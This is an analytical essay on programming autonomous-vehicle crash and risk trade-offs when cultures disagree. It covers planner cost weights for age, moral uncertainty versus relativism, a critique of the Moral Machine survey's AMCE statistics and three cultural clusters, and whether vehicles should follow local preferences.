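# Designing the ethics of autonomous vehicles when cultures disagree: moral uncertainty, value pluralism, and the choice between one rule and regional settings

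## The design decision and the ideas it depends on

An autonomous vehicle is steered by software without continuous control by a person. The software compares possible paths, each of which distributes the risk of injury differently among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. Someone has to choose the rule for comparing these paths, and people in different parts of the world favour different rules. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 40 million decisions about imagined crashes and found that countries' preferences fell into three major clusters (Western, Eastern and Southern).

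Suppose that a manufacturer sells the same model in Germany, Japan and Brazil. On a narrow street, a van pulls out too close for the vehicle to avoid a collision by braking alone. The vehicle can steer left along path A, which runs near a child at the kerb, or right along path B, which runs near a man in his seventies. It has a 1 percent chance of hitting the child on path A and a 1.25 percent chance of hitting the man on path B, and either collision would be equally severe. All numbers in this case are illustrative. The designer has to decide whether the difference in age justifies steering right, which spares the child a risk but exposes the man to one that is 0.25 percentage points higher.

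### Where the choice enters the software

The motion planner is the part of the software that selects a path. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents one with open-source code, so it is easy to find where ethical choices enter. The planner generates many candidate paths and calculates a risk value for every road user on each path. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and chooses the path with the lowest penalty score from the highest level that contains any. It repeats this process at each time step.

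Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle body protects the person. If the harm is 0.4 for each pedestrian in the street case, path A exposes the child to a risk of 0.004 and path B exposes the man to a risk of 0.005.

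The cost of a valid path is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost (roughly, lost time). The risk cost is a weighted sum of the average risk over all road users, the inequality between their risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. A discount then lowers the cost of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. In the street example, path A has lower average risk and less inequality, and the two paths tie on worst harm. Neither pedestrian broke a rule, and comfort and travel time are equal, so the vehicle takes path A and steers towards the child.

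Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender and other personal characteristics out of the harm estimate. Adding age would take one line of code that multiplies the child's risk by some factor before scoring the paths. With a factor of 1.5, the child's risk of 0.004 counts as 0.006, and path B becomes the preferred one. The preferred path changes at a factor of 1.25, which is 0.005 divided by 0.004. Leaving age out is also a setting, because it fixes the factor at 1.

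The same planner also has a hard limit, a maximum acceptable risk, which it applies before comparing costs. The vehicle may take a path that exceeds this limit only when no better class of path exists. If the limit were 0.0045, path B would be excluded, and the age factor would have no effect, whatever its value. If the limit were 0.003, both paths would exceed it, and the planner would disregard comfort and mobility and minimise the risk cost alone. A designer who chooses a threshold can therefore decide the child's case without having thought about children.

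Some planners rank rules instead of adding up costs. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and a "rulebook" puts the rules in order of priority. A lower rule counts only when the higher ones do not separate two outcomes. If a designer ranked a rule for risk to children above a rule for risk to older adults, the vehicle would take path B even if the man's risk were a hundred times the child's. If the designer left the two rules unranked, neither path would count as better and a developer would have to choose between them. The designer could also give the rules equal rank and merge them into one weighted sum, which brings back the age factor. Censi and colleagues' example of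 a harm rule avoids the issue by measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, regardless of age.

Training data is the least visible way for local values to enter the vehicle. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some parameters, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, from recorded data so that the vehicle fits the local driving culture. Drivers in one city might habitually leave more room for children than for older people. If the designer let clearance vary with the kind of pedestrian, the vehicle would learn that habit from them, without anyone having written down a view about age. Censi and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the safety rules at the top of the ranking, so that a learned parameter affects only the choice between paths that the safety rules rank equally.

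### Who makes the choice

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) write in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that balancing safety, efficiency and ethics is currently left mainly to the vehicle's designer. Few of the people who build planners seem to want designers to have that responsibility. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities between conflicting rules after public debate, with developers resolving any remaining ambiguity. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all principles equally in their simulations, but they don't recommend particular weights or a value for the risk limit. They think a consensus among all road users should set both.

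Designers can also leave the decision to someone or something else. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) distinguishes four arrangements. A person may keep control, which on the narrow street would require the occupant to grasp the situation within a second or so. Regulators may shape the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises, as on a highway whose infrastructure controls the cars. The machine may do the moral reasoning itself and explain the result. Or it may choose at random, on the argument that when both options are wrong it is better not to choose deliberately. Dignum objects that random choice leaves nobody accountable or responsible. Three of the four arrangements still leave the designer with work, since someone has to write the machine's reasoning, program the random choice, or build the display the occupant relies on.

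Critics doubt that this matters much if it concerns only crash dilemmas, in which a vehicle cannot avoid harm and its path determines who suffers it. Dignum herself calls the trolley problem, the philosophers' model for such cases, hypothetical and without direct practical application, though she keeps it as an abstraction of many real choices. The narrow street is a milder case, because the vehicle will almost certainly hit nobody on either path. Ordinary driving constantly involves trade-offs of this kind. When Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated a left turn at a junction, their planner turned ahead of an approaching car if it counted only the risk to its own vehicle, but waited if it also counted the risk to other road users. People can disagree about what the vehicle should do at that junction, just as they disagree about the child.

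### Disagreement, uncertainty, pluralism and relativism

Four ideas run together easily in discussions of this problem, and a designer who confuses them will misread both the evidence and the remedies.

Moral disagreement means that different people or groups hold different moral views. Suppose the manufacturer convenes a panel in each of its three countries and asks by what factor to multiply the child's risk. The panels answer 1, 1.2 and 1.8 (these values are again illustrative and not tied to particular countries). Their disagreement may be limited. Dignum, drawing on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, reports that moral values are fairly consistent across cultures while their order of priority varies. All three panels may care about protecting the young and treating people equally, and differ only in how much of one they would give up for the other.

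An engineer who is quite sure that age should never count still faces disagreement, because two of her three panels want a different factor and she has to ship the vehicle to their countries.

Her colleague has exact risk figures but does not know whether a child's longer future gives her a stronger claim to protection. He is morally uncertain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters, in contrast to uncertainty about descriptive ones. If he wondered whether the small figure at the kerb was a child or a short adult, his uncertainty would be factual, and a better camera might resolve it. Moral uncertainty also does not require disagreement, since he could still suspect that all three panels were wrong even if they all returned 1.2.

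Many people feel that the disagreement should make even a confident engineer at least a little less confident. How far one should revise one's moral beliefs because others differ is a separate question, which MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside. A survey in which 60 percent favour the child does not by itself justify 60 percent confidence that the child should have priority. Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty bears on the decision at all. They hold that what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever one believes about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* attributes this view to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, among others. The usual reply, which seems hard to resist, is that a designer cannot look up the true principles and has to release the software with only uncertain beliefs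 to go on.

A person can be a value pluralist and still be completely confident in their moral views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), pluralists hold that there are several distinct values which do not reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue", while monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. A monist who thought that only years of healthy life mattered would decide the street case by adding up the years at stake. A pluralist might be certain that protecting the young and treating people equally are both real values, and that they conflict here. If she steered towards the older man, she could think the choice correct and still reasonably regret giving up equal treatment, because it is a different kind of value from protecting the young.

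A planner that adds weighted costs needs an exchange rate between average risk and inequality, but some pluralists say that certain values have no such rate. Pluralists disagree about whether plural values are ever impossible to compare, and about whether a rational choice is still possible when they are. A designer can also use four separate risk terms without being a pluralist, because a monist can adopt several rules of thumb if they serve the one value better than a direct calculation would.

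Relativism is the idea people most often read into the survey results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates three relativist theses. The descriptive thesis is that societies disagree morally in deep and widespread ways, and that these disagreements matter more than any agreement. This empirical claim is contested. The metaethical thesis is that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group, never absolutely. On this view, "the vehicle ought to favour the child" can be true relative to one of the three societies and false relative to another. The normative thesis is that people should tolerate those with whom they morally disagree. Most philosophers think this does not follow from the other two theses, though many people assume it does.

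Neither the engineer nor her colleague is a relativist. She thinks one factor is right in all three countries and that she knows which one. He thinks there may be such a factor and wishes he knew which one it was. Pluralism does not imply relativism, since a pluralist can hold that the same several values apply to everyone.

Someone who accepts relativism still has to decide whose standards apply. On the more common version, people judge by their own standards, so a designer in Munich would assess a vehicle in Osaka by Munich's standards. On the other version, the standards are those of the people being judged, and it is unclear who those people are when a German company writes the software, a Japanese owner sits in the car and the pedestrian is a visitor from Brazil.

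### One rule or regional settings

Two proposals dominate the practical debate. Under a single compromise rule, the manufacturer installs the same policy for harm and risk in every vehicle, wherever it drives. Under regional settings, the policy depends on the country or region, so a car would change its behaviour when it crossed a border.

The proposals lead to different results in the three countries. The panels' factors of 1, 1.2 and 1.8 average about 1.33, which is above the tipping point of 1.25. A compromise based on the average therefore sends the vehicle along path B in all three countries, even though two of the panels named factors that lead to path A. A compromise based on the middle factor, 1.2, sends it along path A in all three. Regional settings send it along path A in two countries and path B in the third.

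Existing software can accommodate either proposal or a mixture of the two. Censi and colleagues describe an "international rulebook" of rules valid everywhere, to which developers add regional rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Geisslinger and colleagues left their weights open partly because different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones, and they call for further research on how far culture should be allowed to determine the weights. A view about relativism does not by itself settle the choice between the proposals. Someone who believes in one correct answer might accept regional settings to get safer vehicles onto the road, and a relativist might accept a common rule as a treaty between societies.

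The designer first needs to establish what the surveys measured and how far apart the clusters are, then decide which disagreements may influence a vehicle at all, because even a popular preference may be one that nobody should build in. The designer can express the remaining disagreement as moral uncertainty, giving each moral view a weight, and combine the views by averaging their scores or by a procedure modelled on voting or bargaining. Some designs instead keep several values separate until late in the decision. After these steps, the designer can choose between one rule and regional settings, build the result into a planner and test how the vehicle drives.

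## What the surveys show about the three moral clusters

The three clusters come from a single website, the Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues put online in June 2016. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions on it. The site eventually ran in ten languages, and its makers describe it as a "serious game". Visitors played for as long as they liked, saw a summary of their own choices and could share it with friends.

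### What respondents saw

A visitor to the site sees two pictures of the same accident, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In one picture the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. Sometimes one of the groups is inside the car, which is heading for a concrete barrier. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. Each group has between one and five members drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

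Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve cover six attributes, with two dilemmas each: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status. Three more attributes vary at random in every dilemma: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Together, the nine attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

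How the software builds a dilemma affects what the results mean. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary material that, for age, it draws pairs of the same sex from three bands, which are children, adults and the elderly. A boy may be paired with an adult man or an old man, and an adult man with an old man. "Sparing the young" therefore includes sparing an adult over an elderly person. For number, the software puts identical groups on both sides and adds up to four extra characters to one of them. Outside the one random dilemma in each session, no respondent had to choose between three elderly people and one child.

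### How to compute an AMCE

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) turns these clicks into one number per attribute. For age, it is the probability that respondents spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older group, averaged over all the other attributes. This difference is enough because the software assigns the other attributes at random. Younger groups therefore cross on a red light about as often as older groups do, so jaywalking cannot produce a spurious preference for one age.

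Suppose that respondents in one country answer 400 age dilemmas, in which the traffic signals vary as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

| Signals | Dilemmas | Younger group spared | Older group spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 200 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Younger on green, older on red | 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Younger on red, older on green | 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

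Pooling all 400 answers gives 300 in favour of the younger group, or 75 percent against 25 percent, a difference of 0.5. But the pooled figure counts the dilemmas without signals twice as heavily as either of the others, because the site showed them twice as often. The real site also showed dilemmas without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues weighted the three situations equally. In the example, the AMCE is then the average of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, or about 0.47, even though respondents had no overall preference for the young in one of the situations.

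Worldwide, the AMCE for age is 0.49, which is the difference between the probability of sparing the younger group and that of sparing the older one. Every age dilemma sets these two groups against each other, so the probabilities sum to 1, and respondents must have spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. The next strongest preferences were, in descending order, for people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women. Respondents barely favoured pedestrians over passengers, or staying on course over swerving (0.06).

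### How 130 countries became three clusters

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues located respondents by their IP addresses and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample had 101 people and the largest 448,125. They then computed the nine AMCEs for each country and used those nine numbers to represent it.

Next they standardised the numbers by subtracting each attribute's average over all countries and dividing by its standard deviation, roughly a country's typical distance from that average. If the average for age were 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.05 (again illustrative values), a country with an AMCE of 0.42 would get a standardised score of −1.6. Standardising gives all nine attributes the same influence on the clusters. Even if countries hardly differed in their preference for staying on course, that attribute would separate them as much as their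 preference for the young.

The clustering starts with each of the 130 countries in its own cluster. At every step, the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total variance within clusters, a procedure known as Ward's method, until only one cluster remains. The merges form a tree, which an analyst can cut far from the trunk to get many small clusters or near it to get a few large ones, as Awad and colleagues did to get three.

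The researchers found the same clusters when they used only the answers of people who had looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain the grouping. They also tried other clustering methods and other numbers of clusters, and compared their groups with random assignments of countries to nine clusters. They call the pattern "fairly robust". The comparison with random assignments is good evidence that similar countries end up together, but weaker evidence that three is the right number of groups.

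The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions. Within it, the Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries form two separate subgroups. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries with a Confucian tradition, as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of the Latin American countries of Central and South America, France, its overseas territories, and some countries once under French rule. A manufacturer that based regional settings on these clusters would therefore give cars in France the Southern setting, not the Western one.

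The clusters differ most visibly in their preference for sparing the young, which is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The same is true of the preference for sparing people of higher status. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the moderate preference for sparing people who obey traffic signals appear to be equally strong in all three clusters.

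### A weaker preference is not an opposite one

The published comparison of the clusters uses standardised scores, so a negative score for age means only that a country favours the young less than the average country does, not that it prefers to spare the old. The country with an AMCE of 0.42 in the example above has a score of −1.6, yet its respondents still spare the younger group in 71 percent of age dilemmas.

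Awad and colleagues plot the AMCE for age in 87 countries, and the values range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, respondents spare the younger group 70 percent of the time, and at 0.6 they do so 80 percent of the time. The much-discussed difference between cultures over age is therefore about ten percentage points, and respondents in all 87 countries spare the younger group more often than the older one.

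A later reuse of the data shows how the same confusion can arise with a different scale. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, took country scores from the Moral Machine's public website to test whether language models that control robots adapt to local priorities. The website rescales the AMCEs of 117 countries so that the weakest preference becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1:

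score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero means that its respondents had the weakest preference for the larger group among the 117 countries, not that they were indifferent to numbers. Ng and Kasneci point out that, on balance, respondents in all these countries favoured the young, the larger group and people of higher status. They describe a score of 0.50 as the median country, but under this formula it is the midpoint between the two extremes, which may differ from the median.

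Sex may be an exception. Awad and colleagues report a preference for female characters in "nearly all countries", so a few countries may have no preference or may favor male characters.

Ng and Kasneci also changed the question from whom a car should spare to whom a robot should help first, for instance a child or a grandparent in distress. They acknowledge the risk of moving a measure from one setting to another, so they rely on the order of the countries and not on the size of the preferences. This precaution is reasonable for an audit but harder for a vehicle's designer to adopt, because a planner that adds up weighted risks needs a numerical weight for age, which a ranking of countries does not supply.

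### Links with institutions and wealth

Awad and colleagues also tested whether features of a country predict its preferences, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings of countries agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Respondents in more individualistic countries have a stronger preference for sparing more lives (0.50) and for sparing the young (0.43). The weaker preference for the young in collectivist countries fits the idea that collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older members of the community. Respondents are less inclined to spare pedestrians who cross illegally in countries with a stronger rule of law (0.30) and in richer countries (0.34). In countries with more economic inequality, respondents have a stronger preference for sparing people of higher status (0.41).

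These are moderate correlations. A value of 0.43 means the ranking by individualism accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ranking by age preference, so a designer who knew only that a country was collectivist would often guess its position wrongly. Awad and colleagues don't claim to have found the causes. They suggest, for example, that daily contact with inequality may influence people's moral preferences, or that a society's egalitarian norms may shape both its economy and its people's answers. Which explanation is right could matter a good deal when designers decide whether such a preference should influence how a car behaves.

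On average, all three clusters are about equally hard on people who cross illegally, but individual countries' views vary with their institutions. The cluster averages don't show this variation because it occurs within the clusters.

### Who answered

The respondents chose to visit the site, and they don't represent their countries. Most of those who gave personal details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27 percent were women. Awad and colleagues describe their sample as arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who might buy driverless cars first, but pedestrians, who bear much of the risk, are a much broader group.

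Two checks suggest that this skew doesn't change the direction of the main results. Among the 492,921 respondents who completed the survey on age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, none of these characteristics had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women had the stronger preference. Awad and colleagues also reweighted their American respondents by sex, age, income and education to match the American Community Survey, a government survey of the population. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference concerning passengers and pedestrians.

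Selection bias is a bigger problem for the clusters than for the global averages, because it may differ between countries. If the site reached a fairly broad public in one country and mainly well-off graduates in another, the difference in audience might explain some of the apparent difference between cultures. Awad and colleagues reply that their clusters resemble cultural groupings from earlier research and that economic indicators predict the answers. They also find that people in countries culturally closer to the United States give answers more like those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). These findings make it unlikely that the pattern is random noise, but they do less to rule out selection bias, since wealth and culture also affect who goes online and plays such games.

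Sample size is a further problem for the smaller countries. If 101 people each complete one session, they answer about 200 dilemmas about age. The standard error of the resulting AMCE is then roughly 0.06, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.12 in either direction. The values for most countries span only about 0.2 in total. A country with so few respondents could move from one end of that range to the other by chance, so its place in a cluster deserves little confidence. This problem does not affect the United States or other countries with very large samples.

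### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

Every character in the Moral Machine is recognisably a child, an adult or an old person, and every collision kills. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic but say they needed to simplify to keep the project manageable. The simplification has a serious consequence for anyone who wants to use the results to program a planner.

On the narrow street, a respondent who favours an age factor of 1.2 would choose a different path from one who favours 1.8. In the Moral Machine, both would spare the child, because a death is certain on either side. The survey can therefore show whether people give the young any priority, but even with more data from the same dilemmas, it couldn't show how much additional risk they would impose on an older person for the sake of a child.

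Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared how almost 11,000 participants in eight culturally different countries would distribute traffic risks among road users, and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. This suggests that cultures may agree more about everyday driving than about who should die in a crash. It doesn't refute the clusters, because dividing risk among road users is a different question from whether age or status should count, and eight countries are too few to repeat the clustering.

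### What an AMCE leaves out

An AMCE is an average over decisions, so very different populations can have the same one. For example, three countries could each have an AMCE of 0.6 for age, meaning that respondents spare the younger group in 80 percent of dilemmas. In the first, every respondent spares the younger group eight times out of ten and otherwise decides by something else, such as who obeyed the signal. In the second, 80 percent of respondents always spare the younger group and 20 percent always spare the older. In the third, 60 percent always spare the younger group, while 40 percent think age is irrelevant and spare each group half the time. A designer would have good reason to treat these countries differently.

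An AMCE can even favour a group that most respondents lean against. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents lean slightly towards older people and spare them in 55 percent of dilemmas, while the other 40 always spare the young. The young then survive in 67 percent of dilemmas, which gives an AMCE of 0.34 in their favour. There is no evidence that this happened in any real country, but one can't conclude from a positive AMCE that most people in a country favour the young without looking at individual respondents.

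An AMCE also does not measure how strongly people feel. A person who always uses age as a tiebreaker but cares little about it contributes as much to the figure as a person who would be outraged if the car hit the child.

The same limits apply to disagreement within a country. In a country with an AMCE of 0.5, a quarter of the decisions in age dilemmas favour the older group. That share is larger than the gap of about ten points between the countries at the two ends of the range. Some of these decisions will reflect other considerations, such as a child crossing on red, and a national average can't separate them from real disagreement about age. Still, a regional setting based on such an average would go against a substantial number of local choices.

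The coin-tossers in the third country raise another problem, because the Moral Machine has no option for treating people equally. In *Life and Death Decisions*, a 2020 critique, Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people in roughly representative American and British samples (1,174 and 1,178 people) to one of two versions of the survey. One forced a choice between two groups, as the Moral Machine does, and the other also let people choose to have the car treat both alike. People given the extra option showed a preference for equal treatment that the forced choice had hidden.

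The Moral Machine team disputed this. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they objected that the wording made equality sound attractive, since the same policy could be described as indiscriminately killing children and elderly people. They also released unpublished data from sliders that users could adjust after a session, one for each of the nine attributes. Many of the final positions favoured unequal treatment. But each slider's starting position reflected the user's own forced choices, so a user who left it there would appear to endorse inequality. Neither side's evidence seems decisive, and the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded.

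The Eastern cluster's weaker preference for the young could mean that more people there want to protect the old, or that more people there want the car to ignore age and therefore split their answers. Bigman and Gray's samples were American and British, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

The size of an AMCE depends on which groups the survey sets against each other. Awad and colleagues expect that adding equally weighted dilemmas between similar groups, such as old people against old people, would halve the AMCEs for age, sex, fitness, status and species, but leave the AMCE for the number of lives unchanged. The AMCE for age would drop from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if no respondent changed their mind. Their figures for individual characters also look smaller. In the random dilemmas, respondents spared a lone girl only 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult. It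 would therefore be a mistake to treat the ratio of two AMCEs as the rate at which people would trade one value for another.

### Do the clusters hold up?

A related survey on the same website provides the best test of the wider pattern. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports responses to three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway railway car from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the body of the person on the side track stops the car. In Footbridge, he has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the car. On average across countries, 81 percent of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

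The strength of the preferences varied considerably between countries. If these differences are only noise, they should shrink as the samples grow. For the gap between Switch and Loop, they did shrink, and the gap settled at a similar small value everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples, which suggests a real cultural influence. The same check on the nine AMCEs would help show how much of the difference between the three clusters is real.

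The trolley results are also a reason to be careful with the label "Eastern". Americans endorsed sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents, but the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Earlier studies that compared only these countries may therefore have exaggerated the contrast between East and West. Asian countries differed widely from one another, which Awad and colleagues connect with relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, endorsing a sacrifice may be socially risky, because others may see the person as untrustworthy. Relational mobility is measured without classifying countries as Eastern or Western, and across the countries with data it correlated with endorsing sacrifice at between 0.56 and 0.67.

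This study supports the idea that people in different countries lean the same way but to different degrees, as they do on age. It doesn't test the three clusters, and it isn't independent of the first survey because its participants came through the same website. Of those who gave personal details, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32, and 73 percent had a college education.

Later work has mostly taken the clusters or the country data as given. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) sorts countries into the three clusters to compare language models' answers with them. Ng and Kasneci chose the United States, China, Japan and Mexico to span the clusters. Such studies make the clusters more familiar but add no evidence that they are real.

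*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reanalyzes the original decisions without clusters. It fits a separate statistical model to each country, with 24 weights that predict which of two outcomes respondents there will choose. It keeps 137 countries, after dropping those with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those whose model predicts under half of the choices correctly. The second condition is lenient, because random guessing would get about half of them right. The method then treats each country as a single voter on possible policies, so it also ignores disagreement within countries.

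The evidence for the direction of the main preferences is much stronger than the evidence for dividing the world into three clusters. A designer who uses these data at all should probably start from the estimates for individual countries, with their margins of error, and treat the clusters as a rough guide to which countries resemble each other.

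## Deciding which disagreements may count

A designer who programs cars to favour the young because local people want it relies on a short argument:

1. People in this region prefer that vehicles do X.
2. Vehicles should follow the preferences of the region in which they drive.
3. Therefore, vehicles in this region should do X.

Even a perfect survey could establish only the first premise. Going directly from that premise to the conclusion would derive an "ought" solely from an "is", which Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) call the naturalistic fallacy in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. It would be similar to arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The second premise connects the first to the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the second premise is true.

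The second premise looks false as it stands, because it would require the designer to build in a region's preference even when that preference is wrong. Kim and colleagues reject outright a more general version, that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. They point out that most people cheat a little and that whole societies have condoned slavery and racism.

A more modest premise would be that where several rules are morally acceptable, vehicles should follow the one local people prefer. Someone must still decide which rules are acceptable, and the survey results can't determine that. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a statistical model that another team fitted to the Moral Machine data. The model estimates how much value respondents implicitly place on saving, say, a young person rather than an old one, and combines these estimates into a profile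 of each region. Suppose people in one region value members of an ethnic minority less. Cars programmed from an accurate model would reproduce that bias. The designers left ethnicity out of their dilemmas, but that was itself an ethical choice. The resulting profile describes the culture inaccurately, and nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain in it.

Kim and colleagues also object to using ethical rules to limit what a machine learns from observation, because any moral norms it learns within those limits are still based only on what people happen to do. This objection seems less damaging to the modest premise. A town can vote on which of two safe bus routes to adopt without anyone concluding that the vote makes the chosen route morally right.

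### Reasons to follow local preferences

The best reason is legitimacy. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which conventional cars kill 100 people, 80 of them passengers and 20 of them cyclists. Program A would reduce the toll to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but program A cuts deaths by similar proportions in both groups (81 and 75 percent), while program B almost eliminates passenger deaths and barely reduces cyclist deaths. Engineering can't determine which is better, and it would be odd to let a manufacturer decide alone when its customers are the passengers.

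Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, defend a role for majorities on similar grounds. In a constitutional democracy, a majority's preference can become law unless it violates fundamental rights, and they see no reason to treat moral preferences differently. They argue that if majority opinion had no part in public morality, a few people would tyrannise the rest. They make an exception for majorities that vote against an identifiable minority, as when a population that is 70 percent elderly votes to save the elderly. This exception matters for age because every voter belongs to an age group.

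Public acceptance is the other common reason. Awad and colleagues argue that a solution that ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the vehicles. In the example of the two programs, refusing both would lead to 80 more deaths. But this argument would also justify giving in to prejudice if enough buyers insisted on it.

It is also unclear whose acceptance matters. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) discusses earlier work by Bonnefon and colleagues, which found that people favour cars that minimise total deaths but would themselves prefer one that protects them and their families. A manufacturer trying to please these people as customers would therefore build a different car from one seeking their approval as citizens.

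*Crowdsourcing a Moral Machine in a Pluralistic World* (2023) comes closest to defending the second premise. It argues that moral values are plural, and that people can understand a machine as acting morally only from their own perspective. It concludes that vehicles should behave differently in different contexts instead of following one global standard. But people can often recognise a rule as moral without preferring it. Someone in Osaka who would give the young a slight priority can surely see the moral point of a car that treats everyone alike. Even this chapter treats the survey results only as preliminary input to public deliberation.

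Awad and colleagues, who ran the survey, claim less for it. They write that manufacturers and policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of local preferences, which need not be the primary arbiter of policy. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* proposes leaving ethical trade-offs to policy experts, who could use public preferences to break a tie, or could reject them and prepare to explain why. The paper adds that the survey responses alone are not enough to inform how vehicles are programmed. These claims are hard to dispute, but they support only the conclusion that the designer should know what people want.

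Some critics of the project miss this distinction. The philosopher John Harris, whose attack Paulo and colleagues examine at length, compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Bonnefon, who co-authored the survey, has replied that the team never meant to use polling to settle what ought to be done. He thinks citizens should have had a chance to voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

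### Haste, perspective and missing options

Harris also objects to the quality of the answers. He says public morality develops slowly through history, art and experience, whereas the survey collects snap judgments made as if in a computer game. Paulo and colleagues reply that research has not shown philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's. That is a fair reply to anyone who would leave the matter to philosophers, but it doesn't answer Harris's objection to snap judgments.

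Frank and colleagues measured how much such answers depend on circumstances. In the first of seven studies, Americans decided whether a car should kill its only passenger or a single pedestrian. They imagined themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had 5 or 30 seconds to answer. Of those given 5 seconds, 21.5 percent chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given 30. The imagined role made a smaller difference: 32.4 percent of people in the passenger's role chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 22.8 percent in the pedestrian's role.

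The effect of time is somewhat uncertain because Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the participants, including people in the 30-second group who answered within seven seconds. Those who remained in that group may have differed from the other participants in more than the time they had to answer.

A laboratory study in Denmark avoided this problem by keeping all 128 participants. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, with varying numbers of passengers and pedestrians, from all three perspectives. The table gives the share of decisions in which they sacrificed the pedestrians.

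| Imagined role | Up to 60 seconds | Under 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 57.9% | 54.9% |
| Observer | 49.6% | 38.8% |
| Pedestrian | 43.1% | 32.1% |

Changing respondents' role in the scene moved the same people's answers by about 15 percentage points when they had time to think, and by about 23 points when they didn't. In the Moral Machine, countries' AMCEs for sparing the young range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about ten points in the share of decisions. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the role a survey assigns may affect people's answers as much as their country does.

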